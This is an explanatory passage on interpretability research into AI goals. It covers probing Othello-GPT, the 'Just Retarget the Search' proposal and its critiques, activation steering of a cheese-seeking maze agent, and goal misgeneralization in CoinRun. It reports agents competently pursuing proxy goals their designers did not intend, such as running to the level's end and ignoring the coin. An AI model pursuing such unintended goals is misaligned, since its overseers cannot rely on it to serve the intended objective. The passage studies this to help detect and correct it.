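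When a probe fails to find information in a network, it may have ruled out only one format of representation. A sign of this is that the network's behaviour still depends on the information. Othello-GPT's top prediction is an illegal move only about once in 10,000 predictions, which would be hard to achieve without tracking the board, yet linear probes at first failed to find the colours of the pieces. They succeeded once researchers looked for "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. If m is 1 for the current player's pieces and −1 for the opponent's, and t is 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, then a piece is black when m × t = 1, but a linear probe can only add m and t, not multiply them.

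Researchers can also miss information by looking in the wrong place or by testing problems that don't need it. Brinkmann and colleagues' network stores some sections of long paths at tokens that carry no useful information of their own, such as commas. A probe on the final token alone would miss these sections at that stage. Patching the tokens that store them had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away, but a large effect when it was more than five steps away.

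## Inferring a network's goal from its proxies

If a network chooses its actions by comparing internal value estimates, those estimates might reveal its goal. While every door is red, an agent that has learned to seek red things looks the same as one that seeks doors. But if its estimates rise whenever something red is nearby, a researcher could notice that it seeks red things before it encounters a door of another color. Changing the estimates might then redirect the agent without retraining it.

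### Replacing the target

John Wentworth made a proposal along these lines, called "Just Retarget the Search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). It assumes that the network contains a general-purpose search procedure, which can work towards many different goals, and an internal concept of something people would want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. Researchers would find both and make the concept the procedure's target.

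If this worked, the researchers' chosen target would replace whatever mesa-objective training had produced, but they would still have to choose well. Wentworth expects that they would have to write the target in the network's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and replace it repeatedly during training. He doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *The pointer resolution problem* (2024) adds that the network may have a concept of what people care about, but a very fuzzy one.

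### Whether there is one target to replace

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that a network can't compare 10^100 plans using only 10^15 operations. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the selection happens when it decides which plans to generate. Picking one plan out of 10^100 takes 332 bits of selection, and comparing a million plans provides only 20 of them. If researchers change only the target of the comparison, the network will still generate its million plans for the old goal, then choose the one that best fits the new target.

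Shah also points out that A* has a heuristic function as well as a goal, and both would have to change. The grid from the section on relaxations shows what happens otherwise. Suppose a program has stored the true distance from every cell to the old goal at (3,1), and someone moves the goal to (5,5) without updating the table. Leaving ties aside, these are the numbers of cells A* expands before it reaches the new goal:

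| Heuristic function | Cells expanded |
|---|---|
| Manhattan distance to the new goal | 6 |
| None (blind search) | 9 |
| Stored distances to the old goal | 15 |

The old table is worse than no heuristic at all, because it first sends the search down to (3,1).

Wentworth replies that a general-purpose search would generate new heuristics for the new goal. Another commenter doubts that such a search could compete with specialized ones. If you wanted Stockfish to collect pawns instead of winning, its knowledge of which positions win would be of little use, and you would have to recompute its endgame tables. The reply is that a very general AI might pursue its new goal inefficiently but still well enough. The two commenters disagree about how much competition such an AI would face from unaltered AIs.

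The search's place in the system also matters. Shah describes two possibilities. In the first, the whole system is a search. It has a goal function, predicts the results of its actions, plans with A* and carries out the first step. Its single goal function could be replaced, but the system only ever serves one goal, so training is likely to fill it with heuristics specific to that goal. In the second, another part of the system sets subgoals and passes them to an A* routine. This search may be general, but the system's aims come from whatever sets the subgoals.

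Wentworth has something like the second kind in mind, and proposes replacing the target only in the "outermost call". In the example of a route to Seattle by way of Sacramento, replacing the target with Boston in every call would leave the planner unable to plan the first leg of any journey, but if you replace only Seattle, it can still choose useful stops on the way to Boston. Shah accepted that a trained network could have this structure and saw no strong reason retargeting would fail there. He still expects networks to be tuned more closely to their training, with search playing a smaller part.

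### An agent trained to find cheese

The best-known partial test uses a maze-solving network with 3.5 million parameters. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained it to reach a piece of cheese that, in training, was always in the top-right 5-by-5 region of the maze (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a network stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

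*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese from the square where the two routes part, which still mattered after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. An agent that compared the lengths of the two routes would have no reason to use a straight-line distance through walls, so the cheese seems to attract the agent when it is visually close.

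About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues inspected them by eye and found 11 whose activations followed the cheese. They then replaced these channels' activations with ones from other mazes. The agent's most probable move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly carry the location of the cheese, but also something else.

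The layer has 32,768 activations, yet setting a single activation in one of these channels to a large positive value often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. The agent was harder to redirect in larger mazes, and harder to redirect to squares far from its usual path to the top-right corner.

To measure this, Mini and colleagues calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move on the direct path to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 a move, the agent would walk a ten-step path without a detour or pause only 2.6% of the time. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

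They also recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. If each vector controlled how strongly the agent pursued a goal, we would expect both adding and subtracting it to work.

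A simpler reading is that the edits to the cheese channels change where the network detects cheese, and the agent then responds to it as usual. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector is often equivalent to hiding the cheese from the network. Changing what the network detects is enough to redirect the agent, but it is closer to giving the agent a false belief than a new goal. Their experiments don't test whether the agent compares routes, so they leave open whether there was a search to retarget.

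### Later attempts

Dedicated channels may occur only in agents with one kind of target. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a smaller network trained to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. The same channels respond to all four objects, at different strengths. In a maze without locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go for the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time.

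This is probably because activations in this layer are strongly negative while many objects remain and rise as the agent collects them, so raising them all makes the network respond as if the agent already had the blue key. Again, the edit seems to change what the network represents about its situation. It is also hard to predict which offset will lead the agent to which object. In an earlier layer, adding 0.3 worked best for the red key.

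*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) reports a less successful attempt on a transformer with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. Probes predicted the agent's current goal accurately, but so did probes on the raw observations, and steering with the probes' vectors didn't change what the agent pursued. Copying weights worked better. The researcher further trained a copy of the agent on one task, such as hunting cows, then put between 500 and 50,000 of the changed weights into the original, which then did the task as well as the copy. However, each task needed its own weights, and no common setting could point the agent at an arbitrary goal. The post interprets the weights as goal-specific reflexes.

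An agent is easier to redirect when it is designed to take a goal as an input. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), the agent moves towards states whose internal representation resembles that of the goal, so this similarity acts as a value estimate. When the researchers gave a patch of one room the same representation as the goal, the agent often detoured into it, even on runs where it later reached the real goal. The researchers didn't have to find the comparison between state and goal, because it was built into the agent's design.

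A language model may not act on the value that a probe decodes from it. Someone who read only the grid values that Luo and colleagues decoded would have wrongly concluded that the models were heading efficiently for the goal. Behaviour alone can also mislead, because an agent may miss its goal when it is wrong about where things are, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They therefore decode GPT-OSS-20B's map of its surroundings and judge its moves by that map instead of the real one.

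### Why one proxy fits several goals

Even a value estimate that controls behaviour may not identify the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward. If you trained one network on each of these rewards, with the same starting weights and random numbers, both would receive the same rewards and updates and end up identical. You therefore couldn't work out which reward had produced a network by inspecting it.

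The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end of the level lead to different behavior only in new situations. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The network's value output, or critic, gave high values near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

That result did not settle what the agent was after. When the researchers made the wall at the end permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the policy had learned to move right, although the reward had been for the coin. Reading the value output would have given the wrong goal for the policy, even though training had used the critic to shape the policy. The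 Sokoban network's path scores are also an incomplete guide to its reward, because they leave out the penalty for each step.

More varied training helps if the intended goal and the proxy goal conflict in some levels. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. But rarer conflicts may have little effect. If each level is worth 1 point and the goals conflict in one level out of 1,000, an agent that perfectly pursues the proxy goal still averages at least 0.999. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such levels distinguishing levels. When its agents scored low on them, they tended to score high by the proxy goal, which the researchers had never used in training.

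It is hard to guess which of several possible goals an agent will learn. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They tested 108 maze agents, trained on objects of various shapes and colours, on 276 pairs of objects each. Agents trained on a second object kept some of their preference for features of the first.

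The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, even though the agents never had to choose between two rewarded objects during training. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent, and these scores predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of held-out pairs. An agent can therefore have consistent preferences that its designers neither chose nor expected.

### Overestimation through selection

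A proxy can also mislead when it is right on average. Suppose a network chooses the option with the highest estimate from these five:

| Option | True value | Error | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| B | 9 | +3 | 12 |
| C | 11 | −1 | 10 |
| D | 8 | +1 | 9 |
| E | 10 | −1 | 9 |

The errors add up to zero, but the network chooses B, which it overrates by 3 points, and misses C, the best option. In general, an option is more likely to rank first if its error is positive, so the winner's estimate tends to be too high even when the estimates are not too high on average.

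The effect grows with the number of options. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of five estimates is too high by 1.16 on average. This average rises to 2.51 with 100 options and 3.24 with 1,000.

A researcher who tries to infer a network's goal from the situations it rates highest runs into the same bias. If B is the only option near a red object, the researcher may conclude that red objects are the network's goal when the extra 3 points are noise. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the situations with one set of estimates and measuring them with another whose errors are independent. For example, the researcher could check whether the estimates are also too high near red objects in new mazes. If they are, the error is systematic, and a network that chooses by these estimates will seek out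 red objects as if they were its goal.

Replacing the target of a search doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose researchers manage to point a network's search at its own concept of what the user intends, and the concept is slightly wrong. The more plans the network compares, the more it will tend to overrate the one it picks. That plan may still be better than the one a weaker search would have found, but its score becomes a less reliable guide to how good it is.
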